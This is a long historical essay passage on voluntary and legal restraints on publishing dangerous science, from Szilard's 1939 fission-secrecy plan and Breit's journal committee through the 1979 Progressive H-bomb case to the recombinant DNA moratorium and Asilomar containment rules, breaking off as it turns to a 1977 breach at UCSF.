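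His doubt that everyone would comply is therefore the best documented motive, and it had some basis in experience. In late January Joliot had done an experiment showing the fragments of split uranium. Kowarski recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *Lew Kowarski's Interview* (1964) that when he congratulated Joliot, Joliot replied that someone else had surely done it already. Otto Frisch had in fact done so in Copenhagen, and several American laboratories repeated Frisch's experiment that same day.

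It was reasonable to expect the same of the neutron experiment, but that experiment was much harder. Few groups attempted it because finding a few new neutrons among the many needed to cause fission took ingenuity and usually a strong radioactive source. If he had known this, he might have thought the agreement more workable.

The people who asked Joliot did little to remove the doubt. As far as the French knew, the plan came from two Central European refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Szilard was only a guest of the physics department, allowed to experiment there for three months. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written. Weisskopf's telegram said only that "various physicists" had agreed to delay their papers and that he was contacting Blackett and Dirac. Neither he nor Szilard told Joliot that Bohr had agreed or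 that the British were in favour. The senders' low standing probably mattered mainly because it made other physicists' promises harder to believe, and a telegram that mentioned Bohr's agreement and British support could have partly made up for that.

The news reports reinforced the impression that it was too late. The first Science Service report had a headline about an explosive chain reaction and quoted Fermi as saying one was possible. On 16 March the agency reported the French discovery as a confirmation of what Roberts had already seen. The agency was mistaken, because Roberts's late neutrons were a side effect and too few to sustain a chain reaction. Weart thinks it very likely that the Paris team saw this second report, which would have led them to believe that Americans had beaten them and were talking to the press.

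Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes Joliot's refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*, sent before all the Americans had joined. This was probably a paper by Roberts's group, so the two explanations may concern the same work. But the French named the news agency in their cable, and Szilard tried to correct them in his reply. This did not change Joliot's mind, which suggests that the mistake was not decisive by itself. Smyth is also less reliable on the politics of the episode, since he lists Fermi among those who pushed for restraint.

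Joliot did not mention priority or money in his letter. According to Weart, the team feared that if they kept quiet, rivals would eclipse them and they would have trouble funding the development of nuclear power. This fear is plausible because, as Weart describes in the Nuclear Museum's *Spencer Weart's Interview* (2018), Joliot and his wife, Irène Curie, had narrowly missed discovering both the neutron and the positron, and French scientists had struggled for funds through the Depression. The team soon negotiated with the Belgian company that owned the uranium mines of the Congo. Delaying publication of a submitted paper would have protected their claim to the discovery, but it would not have helped them win support from a ministry or a mining company.

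Joliot did not mention these reasons, but that proves little, because few people would give them to a colleague who had just appealed to their conscience. A model of well-meaning actors with shared goals also leaves them out, since it does not account for one laboratory getting credit and funding from a publication that could harm everyone.

It is harder to tell whether the model covers a belief in open science. Weart reports that Joliot felt strongly about the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. If he valued openness because it helped everyone, he shared Szilard's goals but weighed the effects differently. If he thought secrecy was wrong whatever its effects, the model leaves out this motive too.

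Openness brought benefits. In the Nuclear Museum's *World War II*, Kowarski calls the team's relationship with Fermi until about September 1939 "a kind of collaboration by publication", in which each group used the other's results. But the private exchange of manuscripts would have preserved most of these benefits for the two laboratories. Joliot also said that he supported an agreement in principle. Unless he was only being polite, this suggests that he would have accepted some secrecy.

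Finally, the French did not expect anyone to build a bomb for many years, if ever. Physicists then imagined that a bomb would need tons of natural uranium, and Weart says they were entirely correct to think such a device impractical. Nobody had yet discovered plutonium or seriously considered separating a large amount of the rare uranium-235. Nuclear power seemed much closer. Fermi and Bohr had similar doubts about a bomb but went along with the delay, so scepticism alone did not require a refusal.

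Like Fermi and Bohr, the French also objected that copies of papers passing among four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union, even if every laboratory joined and no one was disloyal. Physicists there already understood why chain reactions mattered. On this view, the agreement would have deprived its members of public credit while keeping little from the people it was aimed at.

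The documents most strongly suggest that Joliot published because he believed others would do so anyway. Waiting to find out was risky for his team, which wanted priority and funding and could have lost both if someone else published first.

### What publication set off

The French estimate was too high, which made it more alarming than Columbia's figure of about two neutrons. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson decided to warn the government and begin his own uranium experiments. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart says the two German letters were independent and simultaneous, so the same news probably prompted both.

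Weart is confident that the paper precipitated official research programmes in Britain and Germany. He is more tentative about the Soviet Union, where he writes that the French work "may also have played a role" and perhaps led Igor Kurchatov and others to write to the Academy of Sciences. His sources for the three countries are later histories and a biography of Kurchatov. Other accounts do not trace these effects. Smyth records only that publication continued freely for about another year, and the Department of Energy's biography turns next to Szilard's later experiments.

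It is harder to say what would have happened if Joliot had agreed. German chemists had discovered fission, the March paper had revealed that fission released neutrons, and newspapers were discussing explosions. A German physicist could have warned his government on that basis. The April paper probably brought the warnings forward, but nobody can say by how much. It also alerted Britain, which was on the side Szilard wanted to protect.

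Weart concludes that the effort "failed disastrously". Szilard was calmer at the time. On 5 July he wrote to Joliot that he regretted the lack of a universally accepted policy, but that as far as he could see nobody had yet raised the really dangerous questions. He thought it might be possible later to halt certain types of publication as "a sort of second line of defense". He may have been polite because he hoped for Joliot's help, but his tone also reflects the limited damage, since the French had not published a way to build a reactor or a bomb.

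The telegrams had failed to stop publication on fission, but after war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on it. Those in the United States and other neutral countries mostly carried on. In April 1940 Szilard drafted another letter to Joliot that mentioned reports of secret uranium work in Germany and asked whether his view of secrecy had changed. The Americans were still publishing by then, and they dealt with the problem through their journals.

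### Rotblat's silence

In early 1939 Joseph Rotblat was working in a small Warsaw laboratory with much less radium than Fermi had had in Rome. According to *Joseph Rotblat* (Finney, 2007), many of his experiments used gold borrowed from the Bank of Poland, which he had to return to the vaults every evening. He grew tired of the journeys and switched to another heavy element, which happened to be uranium. When he heard about fission he already had what he needed, and within a week he had shown that fission released extra neutrons.

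Neither the Paris team nor Szilard's friends had anticipated Rotblat's work in Warsaw. Joliot was right that an agreement would have to reach everyone capable of such work. Rotblat's case shows how hard that would have been, since he made up for a lack of equipment with ingenuity and luck.

By February Rotblat had calculated that a chain reaction could release its energy in less than a microsecond, causing an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says he tried to push the idea out of his mind because weapons were no business of a pure scientist. In a 1985 essay quoted by The Independent, he compared himself to someone ignoring the first symptoms of a fatal disease.

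Nobody had asked him to stay silent, and he did not ask anyone else to promise the same. But his silence could not keep the neutron result secret, because a group in Paris published it in March and a group at Columbia in April. It also left him alone with the fear that other scientists, particularly in Germany, would have fewer scruples. He moved to Liverpool that year and spent the summer unable to decide what to do.

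According to the CERN Courier, Rotblat confided his idea of a bomb to Ludwik Wertenstein, the director of the laboratory in Warsaw, on a visit there shortly before Germany invaded Poland. After the invasion, he decided that Britain needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. Finney writes that in late November 1939 Rotblat explained to James Chadwick, the head of physics at Liverpool, how such a weapon might work. Rotblat left discouraged, but a few days later Chadwick came to discuss the experiments they would need.

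Rotblat's fear of a German bomb hardly changed during 1939. At first it made him reluctant to think about the weapon, but once war began it persuaded him to help build one. An agreement to withhold knowledge can likewise fail without any cheating if a member comes to believe that the enemy will acquire the knowledge anyway.

Rotblat joined the American bomb project at Los Alamos in 1944 and left at the end of that year, after learning that the Germans had given up their own. In the *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his essay, he writes that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation.

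## Journal control of fission papers from 1940

Once the war had silenced physicists in Britain, France and Germany, secrecy on fission depended mainly on the Americans, and a few editors handled nearly all of their important papers. This made secrecy easier to arrange than in the spring of 1939, when Joliot's refusal alone had ended Szilard's plan for it. In the summer of 1940 Gregory Breit persuaded those editors to let a committee of scientists see fission papers before publication. The restraint held until August 1945, when the American government published its own account of the bomb project.

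The possibility of a bomb was already common knowledge in 1939, as *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) describes, so it was too late to keep the basic idea secret. Physicists could still withhold later results, especially on whether a reactor (a device that sustains a steady chain reaction) would work.

### Papers withheld one at a time

Szilard first withheld a paper of his own. In February 1940 he finished long calculations suggesting that a reactor was a strong possibility, sent them to the *Physical Review*, and asked the journal not to print them until further notice. In late April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof.

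Szilard knew that giving up publication was a lot to ask of physicists at the start of their careers. He had suggested to Lyman Briggs, the head of a new government committee on uranium, that young physicists who did so might receive extra pay from a special fund. The committee did very little. When it met in late April, the only response Szilard got on secrecy came from Admiral Harold Bowen, who suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

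Meanwhile Anderson and Fermi had measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The reactor they had in mind needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and graphite, a form of carbon, was the most practical candidate. The result was encouraging. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the number, and Fermi lost his temper at what he considered an absurd request. But Pegram, who had let the Columbia papers go to print in 1939, reconsidered and asked Fermi to keep the work secret. Fermi complied without changing his opinion, as he had in 1939.

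In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Weart thinks the paper could have given the Germans an essential clue. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret and implied that there was an official effort to withhold such work, though the government had recently left the matter to the scientists. Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay his paper.

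These papers stayed out of print because Szilard or Pegram happened to know about them and the authors gave way. Nobody was checking for others. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process that Turner predicted. They were studying new elements and had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped win support for a more systematic arrangement.

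### How Breit's committee worked

Breit had known Szilard and Wigner for years and discussed secrecy with them at length. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and at a meeting of its National Research Council he argued for censorship. Some members were sceptical, but the council set up a committee on publications, with Breit in charge of a subcommittee on uranium. In *Gregory Breit* (1975), a telephone interview with Weart, he recalled describing the subcommittee's subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium.

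*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. The accounts also differ on who headed the parent committee. Breit remembered Frank Jewett, but Smyth, writing thirty years closer to the events, names the Princeton mathematician Luther Eisenhart and lists all the members. Pegram, Wigner, Briggs and the chemist Harold Urey sat on Breit's subcommittee.

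An editor who doubted whether to print a paper sent it to Breit, either directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually mailed it to all the members for comment and then told the editor their decision. They allowed harmless papers to be published and withheld sensitive ones, which they circulated among a limited number of researchers so that those researchers could go on using each other's results. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, in a book or another form, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

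Szilard had offered much the same bargain in 1939, but Breit's version worked through the journals, so a dissenting American author would have needed a journal outside the arrangement. Scientists in Britain and France were also withholding the same kind of work by then. Breit's request came from a body of the National Academy, whereas Joliot had heard mainly from two refugees. Breit recalled that he left Szilard off his list of trusted readers because of prejudice against him.

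The arrangement was voluntary, and the government had no part in running it. Breit chose readers he trusted, though no official had cleared them. He remembered having great difficulty over the physicist Hans Bethe because someone in a high position feared Bethe was unreliable.

Editors also had to recognise which papers were dangerous. By Smyth's account they referred only doubtful cases, but a doubtful case could easily look innocent. Even the people who wrote the Berkeley letter had not noticed why it mattered.

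### What the war changed

Breit wrote his letters as German troops were pursuing the defeated French army. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told him that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". Some scientists had misgivings, but the editors agreed, and within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled the publication of American fission research.

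The war also reduced the risk of losing credit by delaying publication. In 1939 Joliot had feared that rivals would publish first. By mid-1940 most of the likely rivals were also withholding results, and an American author whose dated manuscript was on file with a journal had much less to lose by waiting.

Smyth judged the arrangement very successful and praised the scientists' complete cooperation. But after the first year or so, most American physicists had gone into war work, and editors referred almost no papers to Breit. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of a history by Alex Wellerstein, describes how scientists' self-censorship rapidly gave way to formal secrecy, under which the bomb project strictly divided up information among its staff. The journals' arrangement therefore explains most of the silence of 1940 and 1941, but much less of the silence that followed.

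In January 1941 Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and two colleagues sent the *Physical Review* evidence that they might have found plutonium, and in March a second paper confirmed it. The journal had published the Berkeley letter in June 1940, but it did not publish either of these papers until 1946.

### Did the carbon secret keep Germany from a reactor?

Weart makes the largest claim for the benefits of secrecy, writing that publishing Fermi's carbon result "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. German scientists measured carbon themselves and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water, a rare form of water, and never obtained enough. If they had read Fermi's result, they might have questioned their own measurement.

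If there was such a benefit, it came from Pegram's request to Fermi, which he made before Breit's committee was working.

Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made the German measurement in January 1941. After the war Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist in the German project, blamed it for his group's neglect of graphite, and many popular accounts repeat the story of Bothe's mistake. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) challenges that story. It translates the wartime German reports and recalculates the measurements with modern data.

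They conclude that Bothe was right about the graphite he had, which contained more neutron-absorbing impurities than any graphite Fermi's group considered. His figure was somewhat too high because he relied on an incorrect older measurement, which the Americans also used. He wrongly blamed the carbon itself rather than the impurities, but within months another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had found the impurities.

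The German Army knew about them when it reviewed the project in February 1942. It still rejected carbon in its report because the reviewers thought a purer kind was practically impossible to make. Coke, the raw material for graphite, was desperately short, and the steel industry needed it. The Army also wanted research that would help win the war soon, and it handed the uranium work to a civilian ministry. Park and colleagues therefore consider giving up graphite a rational decision rather than an oversight.

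The Americans came close to the same conclusion. Ordinary American graphite was so marginal that Szilard and Fermi seriously considered other materials, until colleagues found an unusually pure source of coke in the winter of 1941–42. Fermi's encouraging number from 1940 was close to the modern value for pure carbon, but Park and colleagues think he almost certainly reached it by mistake, since the graphite he measured was not pure.

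A German reader would not have known that. Heisenberg had predicted the same value from theory in 1939, so Fermi's paper would have given him a reason to doubt Bothe and to suspect impurities sooner. In 1947 a manager at Siemens, which made Bothe's graphite, told Heisenberg that the company could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940. If the manager was right, German physicists might have made a better measurement. They would still have needed hundreds of tons of pure graphite while Germany was short of coke, and the army would have had to be willing to pay for it.

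The evidence therefore supports little more than Weart's "conceivably". Publication could have prolonged German interest in graphite, but it probably would not have produced a reactor. The silence also affected friendly scientists. Members of Joliot's team who escaped to Britain in 1940 were committed to heavy water, and the British followed their lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. Weart notes that Fermi's result could have changed their direction too.

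### What the silence gave away

In April 1942, after failing to persuade his colleagues or government officials, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that the country urgently needed its own nuclear research programme. According to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, Flerov became more determined when he found that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that there was a secret project.

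Flerov could plausibly have noticed a lack of fission papers, since American papers on the subject had become scarce, but popular accounts get some details wrong. The Linda Hall Library says he searched journals such as *Physical Review Letters* and found that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. That journal did not exist until 1958, and McMillan and Abelson's letter had appeared less than two years before Flerov wrote to Stalin.

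Flerov could discover the censorship easily because it was public. Time reported during the war that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications. It also reported that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because it had so little new material.

The absence of fission papers was what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Letting harmless papers through, as Breit's committee did, makes such a gap less obvious. But once most of the authors had left for war work, there were too few papers to fill the journals.

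Soviet leaders had other sources of information. In February 1941, more than a year before Flerov's letter, the physicist V. A. Maslov urged the defence commissar to organise work on military uses of atomic energy. His *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) relied on recent research papers, most of them published abroad. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, Soviet intelligence reported that Britain and the United States were beginning a huge effort to build a fission weapon.

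Stalin started a small weapons programme in late 1942 and early 1943. According to the Wilson Center's summary of a letter from Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, to the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria, he did so because of intelligence reports and pressure from Soviet scientists. According to the review of Holloway's book, Flerov's letter probably would not have made a difference by itself. The silence in the journals suggested that a project existed, but spies could report what it was doing, and journal control could not prevent that.

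### Release in 1945 and 1946

The American government published the Smyth Report within days of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The report discussed plutonium in some detail, so much of the content of the journals' withheld papers was no longer secret. But Breit had promised that the papers would be published without saying who would decide when it was safe.

John Tate, still the editor of the *Physical Review*, ultimately decided whether to publish the withheld papers. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reconstructs the decision from a folder of letters in the journal's archive. On 5 March 1946 Tate sent a list of 18 withheld letters and articles to Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, and offered him the chance to stop their publication. Condon replied three weeks later that further delay would only hold back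 research. But because there was so much "spy scare hysteria", he wanted Tate to check with Richard Tolman, who had led the bomb project's committee on declassification.

Tolman answered that a paper belonged to its author, and that neither author nor editor had any legal duty to consult anyone. He thought a prudent editor would still take advice, because a paper might break the Espionage Act, and he recommended an official at the bomb project. Nothing in the folder shows whether Tate consulted the official. It was a little late to stop the shorter pieces by the time Tate wrote to Tolman, and many of the papers appeared in the April issue.

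Authors waited up to six years for publication, but the discoverers of plutonium kept the credit. Seaborg and McMillan shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

Manley (1950), a Los Alamos physicist who worked on declassification, quoted a committee's opinion that concealing scientific information could not contribute to national security in the long term. Congress took a stricter view and created a legal category called restricted data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In the 1954 version of the law, this category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has released them. The definition does not depend on who produced the data, so it can include information that a private citizen works out independently.

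### The *Progressive* case

In February 1979 the *Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland about how the hydrogen bomb works, and asked the department to check its accuracy. Officials replied that parts of the article were restricted data and offered to help rewrite them. This was a request for redaction, like the one biologists' advisers would make decades later. The magazine's lawyer answered that the *Progressive* would publish the article unless the government promptly obtained a court order.

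The government obtained a temporary order on 9 March and a longer-lasting injunction on 26 March. The federal judge's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979) sets out both sides' arguments. The magazine argued that Morland had used only public information, that other countries already had this information or could get it, and that the Constitution's protection of the press forbade peacetime censorship based on guesswork. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, said publication would show that American security did not rest on an "oppressive and ineffective system of secrecy".

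The government replied that the article contained a core of previously unpublished information. It also argued that it could censor public facts if combining them created a new danger. Bethe, whose reliability had been questioned in 1940, supported the government with an affidavit stating that the public literature did not reveal the article's main design ideas.

Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. By his count, only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American test. He saw no reason why public debate about secrecy needed the technical details.

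His main argument was that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe press freedom, but a later court could correct the error. Wrongly allowing publication might help bring about a nuclear war, which nobody could reverse. This resembles the general case against unilateral release, but used alone it would let a judge ban almost any publication by imagining a terrible enough result. The argument therefore depends on how much the article would contribute to that result.

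Warren had little way to measure that. He argued that rare skill can extract secrets from public material, and cited as proof the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who estimated the power of the first atomic explosion from a magazine photograph. He took this to mean that Morland's work added something of value, but it also meant that someone else might do the same.

The Federation of American Scientists urged both sides to settle and warned that recombinant DNA might one day cause a similar conflict. Warren offered the two sides a panel of five mediators, including weapons scientists and people from the media. They did not accept, and he issued the injunction that day. He believed it was the first of its kind against a publication in American history.

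The order against the *Progressive* lasted less than six months. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, described the hydrogen bomb's principles in a letter to a senator, and copies went to several newspapers. On Saturday 15 September 1979 the government obtained an order against one of them, the *Daily Californian*. The next day the *Madison Press Connection*, which no order covered, printed the letter in an extra edition. Its circulation was 11,398, according to Time's *Printing atomic "secrets"*. On Monday the Justice Department moved to drop both cases, and the *Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

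Breit's committee had no legal power, but it needed the cooperation of only a few editors, who shared Breit's fears. In 1979 the government had legal power but had to use it against one publisher at a time, while any newspaper in the country could print Hansen's letter. Some journalists also regarded the secrecy itself as the danger.

The lawsuit may also have helped reveal the secret. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* asks whether the government leaked it by trying to suppress Morland's drawings. A press report from the time, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, reports that officials suspected someone had passed on material from the government's own sealed court filings. A lawyer for the magazine denied that his clients had given Morland's research to Hansen.

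When the Justice Department dropped the suit, its spokesman told reporters that Hansen's letter contained the three critical concepts the government had been trying to protect. UPI's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979) reported that administration sources also called the letter more accurate than Morland's article. These statements gave foreign weapons designers official confirmation of an amateur's letter they might otherwise have doubted.

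## The public moratorium on recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. They feared that an engineered microbe would escape from a laboratory, so they asked for a halt to the work itself, whereas the physicists of 1939 and 1940 had continued their experiments and tried to hold back the results. One careless group could have exposed everyone to such a microbe, whatever precautions the others took.

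### One laboratory stops alone

Berg studied SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in animals. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. In the summer of 1971 she described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that bacteria carrying a cancer gene might spread among people and telephoned Berg to urge him to stop.

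The historian Doogab Yi uses interviews and letters to reconstruct what followed in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). Mertz gave up the experiment. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he suspended the work that winter. Mertz then found a much simpler way to join pieces of DNA, and in 1972 she made the combination she had originally planned. Someone at a meeting asked whether she had put it into bacteria, and she replied that she had sterilised it instead.

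Berg's decision bound nobody outside his laboratory. Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), applied the simpler method to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. By March 1973 they had recombinant plasmids multiplying in bacteria. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then joined them without telling Berg, and by October they had put frog genes into bacteria. Having seen what happened to Mertz, Morrow chose frog DNA because it was unlikely to raise safety concerns.

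None of them used tumour virus genes, so they did not do what Berg had given up. But Yi concludes that the suspension inadvertently gave Cohen and Boyer their opportunity. Berg was upset that his group had lost the claim to have cloned genes first, which was the kind of loss Wigner had feared in 1939.

Other researchers began telephoning Berg for materials. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a magazine history of the controversy, he recalled that callers would describe "some kind of horror experiment" and that, when he questioned them, he found they had not thought about the risks. Time's *Doomsday* reported that some of them planned the same tumour virus experiment he had given up two years earlier.

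Meanwhile, in January 1973, Berg helped to organise a meeting of about 100 researchers at the Asilomar Conference Center in California, mostly about the hazards of tumour viruses. Not everyone there favoured caution. Francis Black of Yale said that losing five or ten lives might be acceptable given the number that cancer research would save.

That June, Boyer described the new plasmid experiments at a conference in New Hampshire. The participants voted to raise the matter with the National Academy of Sciences. The two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to ask for a study committee and published their letter in *Science*. According to slides by the biologist David Baltimore (2022), the academy was slow to respond, and Berg called a few people and put together a committee himself.

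### What the letter asked for

Berg's committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974, and the letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July. *Nature* and the academy's *Proceedings* also printed it. The signatories asked scientists to defer only two classes of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join genes from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The signatories also advised scientists not to join other animal DNA to plasmids lightly, but did not ask them to stop.

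They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American work of this kind, to set up a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines. They called for an international meeting early the next year to decide how the research could continue.

The promised meeting made the moratorium easier to accept, because a researcher who disliked it could expect to argue against it within months, with most of the other people it affected present. Weisskopf's 1939 telegram had offered no end point. According to Distillations, James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and who signed the letter, proposed the meeting partly to limit the delay. The meeting also reduced the temptation to cheat, because a laboratory that waited would lose little time to its rivals.

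Boyer and Cohen were not on the committee, but they also signed, and their signatures mattered. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the enzyme that most people used to cut DNA, and Cohen had isolated the plasmid used in the first experiments. Someone planning a deferred experiment would therefore probably have needed materials from a person who had publicly opposed it. This gave the suppliers only partial control over such experiments, because the method was so simple that Berg thought it "made it possible for anybody to do anything".

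### From a halt to graded containment

The second Asilomar conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. Published counts vary, but this one comes from the organizers.

The participants at the Asilomar conference replaced the moratorium with graded containment. Scientists could resume most experiments if they took precautions that matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of physical containment.

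| Level of risk | Experiments | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations that should not make an organism noticeably more harmful or harder to treat | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that creates sprays |
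| Moderate | Some probability of an organism that could cause significant disease or ecological damage | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure below that of the surroundings |
| High | Potentially severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated waste and exhaust air |

Biological containment added a second barrier. Researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory and DNA carriers that could grow only in particular hosts, so the organisms should die if someone spilled a culture or breathed it in. Participants designed such strains in unscheduled workshops between the sessions and expected the strains to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude.

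The halt continued after the conference for a small part of the research. The participants agreed that nobody should yet clone DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or DNA containing toxin genes, or grow more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

Graded containment requires an estimate of the risk, and in 1975 there was little evidence to base one on. The *Summary Statement* says that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". It proposed starting with strict precautions and revising them as researchers learned more. A simple halt would not have allowed this, because it would have produced little new knowledge about the organisms.

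Within a day of the conference, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment. The biological levels, EK1 to EK3, were named after the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, on average only one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory at EK2, and at EK3 researchers had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

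### Objections and agreement at Asilomar

Watson arrived at Asilomar regretting that he had signed the call for a moratorium. He wanted the moratorium to end, with or without guidelines, and argued that nobody could measure the risks. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, feared that the debate would needlessly disturb the public and lead to harmful restrictions on all research. As a young physicist, Abelson had co-written the Berkeley letter of 1940 that helped win support for tighter secrecy on fission.

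Stanley Falkow, who worked on plasmids, complained that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who studied microorganisms, while virologists dominated the discussion. Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* reports that Berg noticed a broader tendency among scientists to acknowledge the risks of other people's experiments but not of their own. A joint meeting offsets some of this bias because the other participants judge each scientist's work as outsiders.

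By the last evening the discussion had stalled. Several lawyers then explained that a technician who fell ill might sue the head of the laboratory, and that an escaped organism could bring far larger claims. Berg recalled that the lawyers "put the fear of God into the audience". The organisers worked late into the night on a provisional statement and presented it the next morning.

The participants debated it section by section, proposed amendments and voted by show of hands. Berg and colleagues describe the acceptance of the recommendations as nearly unanimous. Twenty years later, Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recalled outspoken opposition from some of the more notable participants. Both accounts can be true if the opponents were prominent but few. But a show of hands in front of colleagues and reporters is a poor guide to private opinion, and the participants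 still disagreed about the risks. They agreed to the recommendations because the weakened bacteria gave them a way to resume work, and because many feared lawsuits or government regulation if they failed to agree.

The participants did not discuss the fifth section of the provisional statement, and the organisers dropped it from the final version because it mainly concerned American institutions. They instead gave the academy a separate outline of possible ways to monitor compliance.

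### Did everyone observe the moratorium?

Berg and Singer wrote that scientists universally observed the moratorium, and the National Library of Medicine uses the same words. Neither account says how anyone checked, and Berg and Singer had reason to remember the effort favourably because they helped organise it. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, the physician Robert Cook-Deegan writes more cautiously that no violations of the voluntary phase are known to have occurred.

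The value of that statement depends on how likely a breach was to come to light. The moratorium had no inspectors and no register of experiments. A breach would have become known if the researcher published it, if a colleague or technician talked, or if someone traced a request for materials. In 1974 the field was small and its members were in constant contact. An academic who did a forbidden experiment for credit would eventually have had to publish it. A university laboratory is therefore unlikely to have made a major discovery by breaking the moratorium and kept it secret for decades. A failed or minor experiment could easily have gone unnoticed.

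The moratorium's modest demands also helped. It lasted seven months and covered only some experiments, and laboratories could prepare for the rest of their work in the meantime. Some people did make real sacrifices, including Baltimore, who set aside his own studies of polio with the new technique. But the moratorium provides less evidence about whether scientists would hold back for several years from something they badly wanted to do.

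At least one determined sceptic seems to have complied with the moratorium. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School openly called the dangers imaginary, and an environmental group later used a freedom of information request to show that the NIH had no formal agreement on file for his recombinant DNA experiments. Investigators found that he had misled Harvard's safety committee about his grants while trying to hurry its approval, but they found no breach of the laboratory rules. Cook-Deegan adds that Thomas had not broken the earlier moratorium either.

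Almost any competent laboratory could have broken the moratorium, including company and government laboratories that had no need to publish. As far as anyone knows, laboratories working in the open observed it, but nobody had a way to find out whether the others did.

Funders gave the later rules more force. The NIH could refuse or withdraw money, and it held up Thomas's grants for recombinant DNA work for five months while investigators looked into his case. In 1980 the physician Martin Cline treated two patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA. This violated American rules, which applied even abroad to any experiment with molecules made with federal money. Cline lost several grants and resigned as chair of his department.

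Private companies were outside this system. According to Cook-Deegan, privately funded researchers generally followed the guidelines voluntarily, partly because they understood that a scandal could endanger the whole field. Members of Congress who wanted firmer rules had introduced 16 bills by 1978, one of which included fines of up to $50,000 and prison sentences, but none became law.

### The insulin race at UCSF

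The best-known breach was of the NIH guidelines in early 1977, two years after the moratorium ended. Several groups, including Howard Goodman's laboratory at UCSF, were racing to clone the insulin gene, a step towards making insulin in bacteria for people with diabetes. By then the guidelines allowed this experiment but restricted the materials researchers could use.

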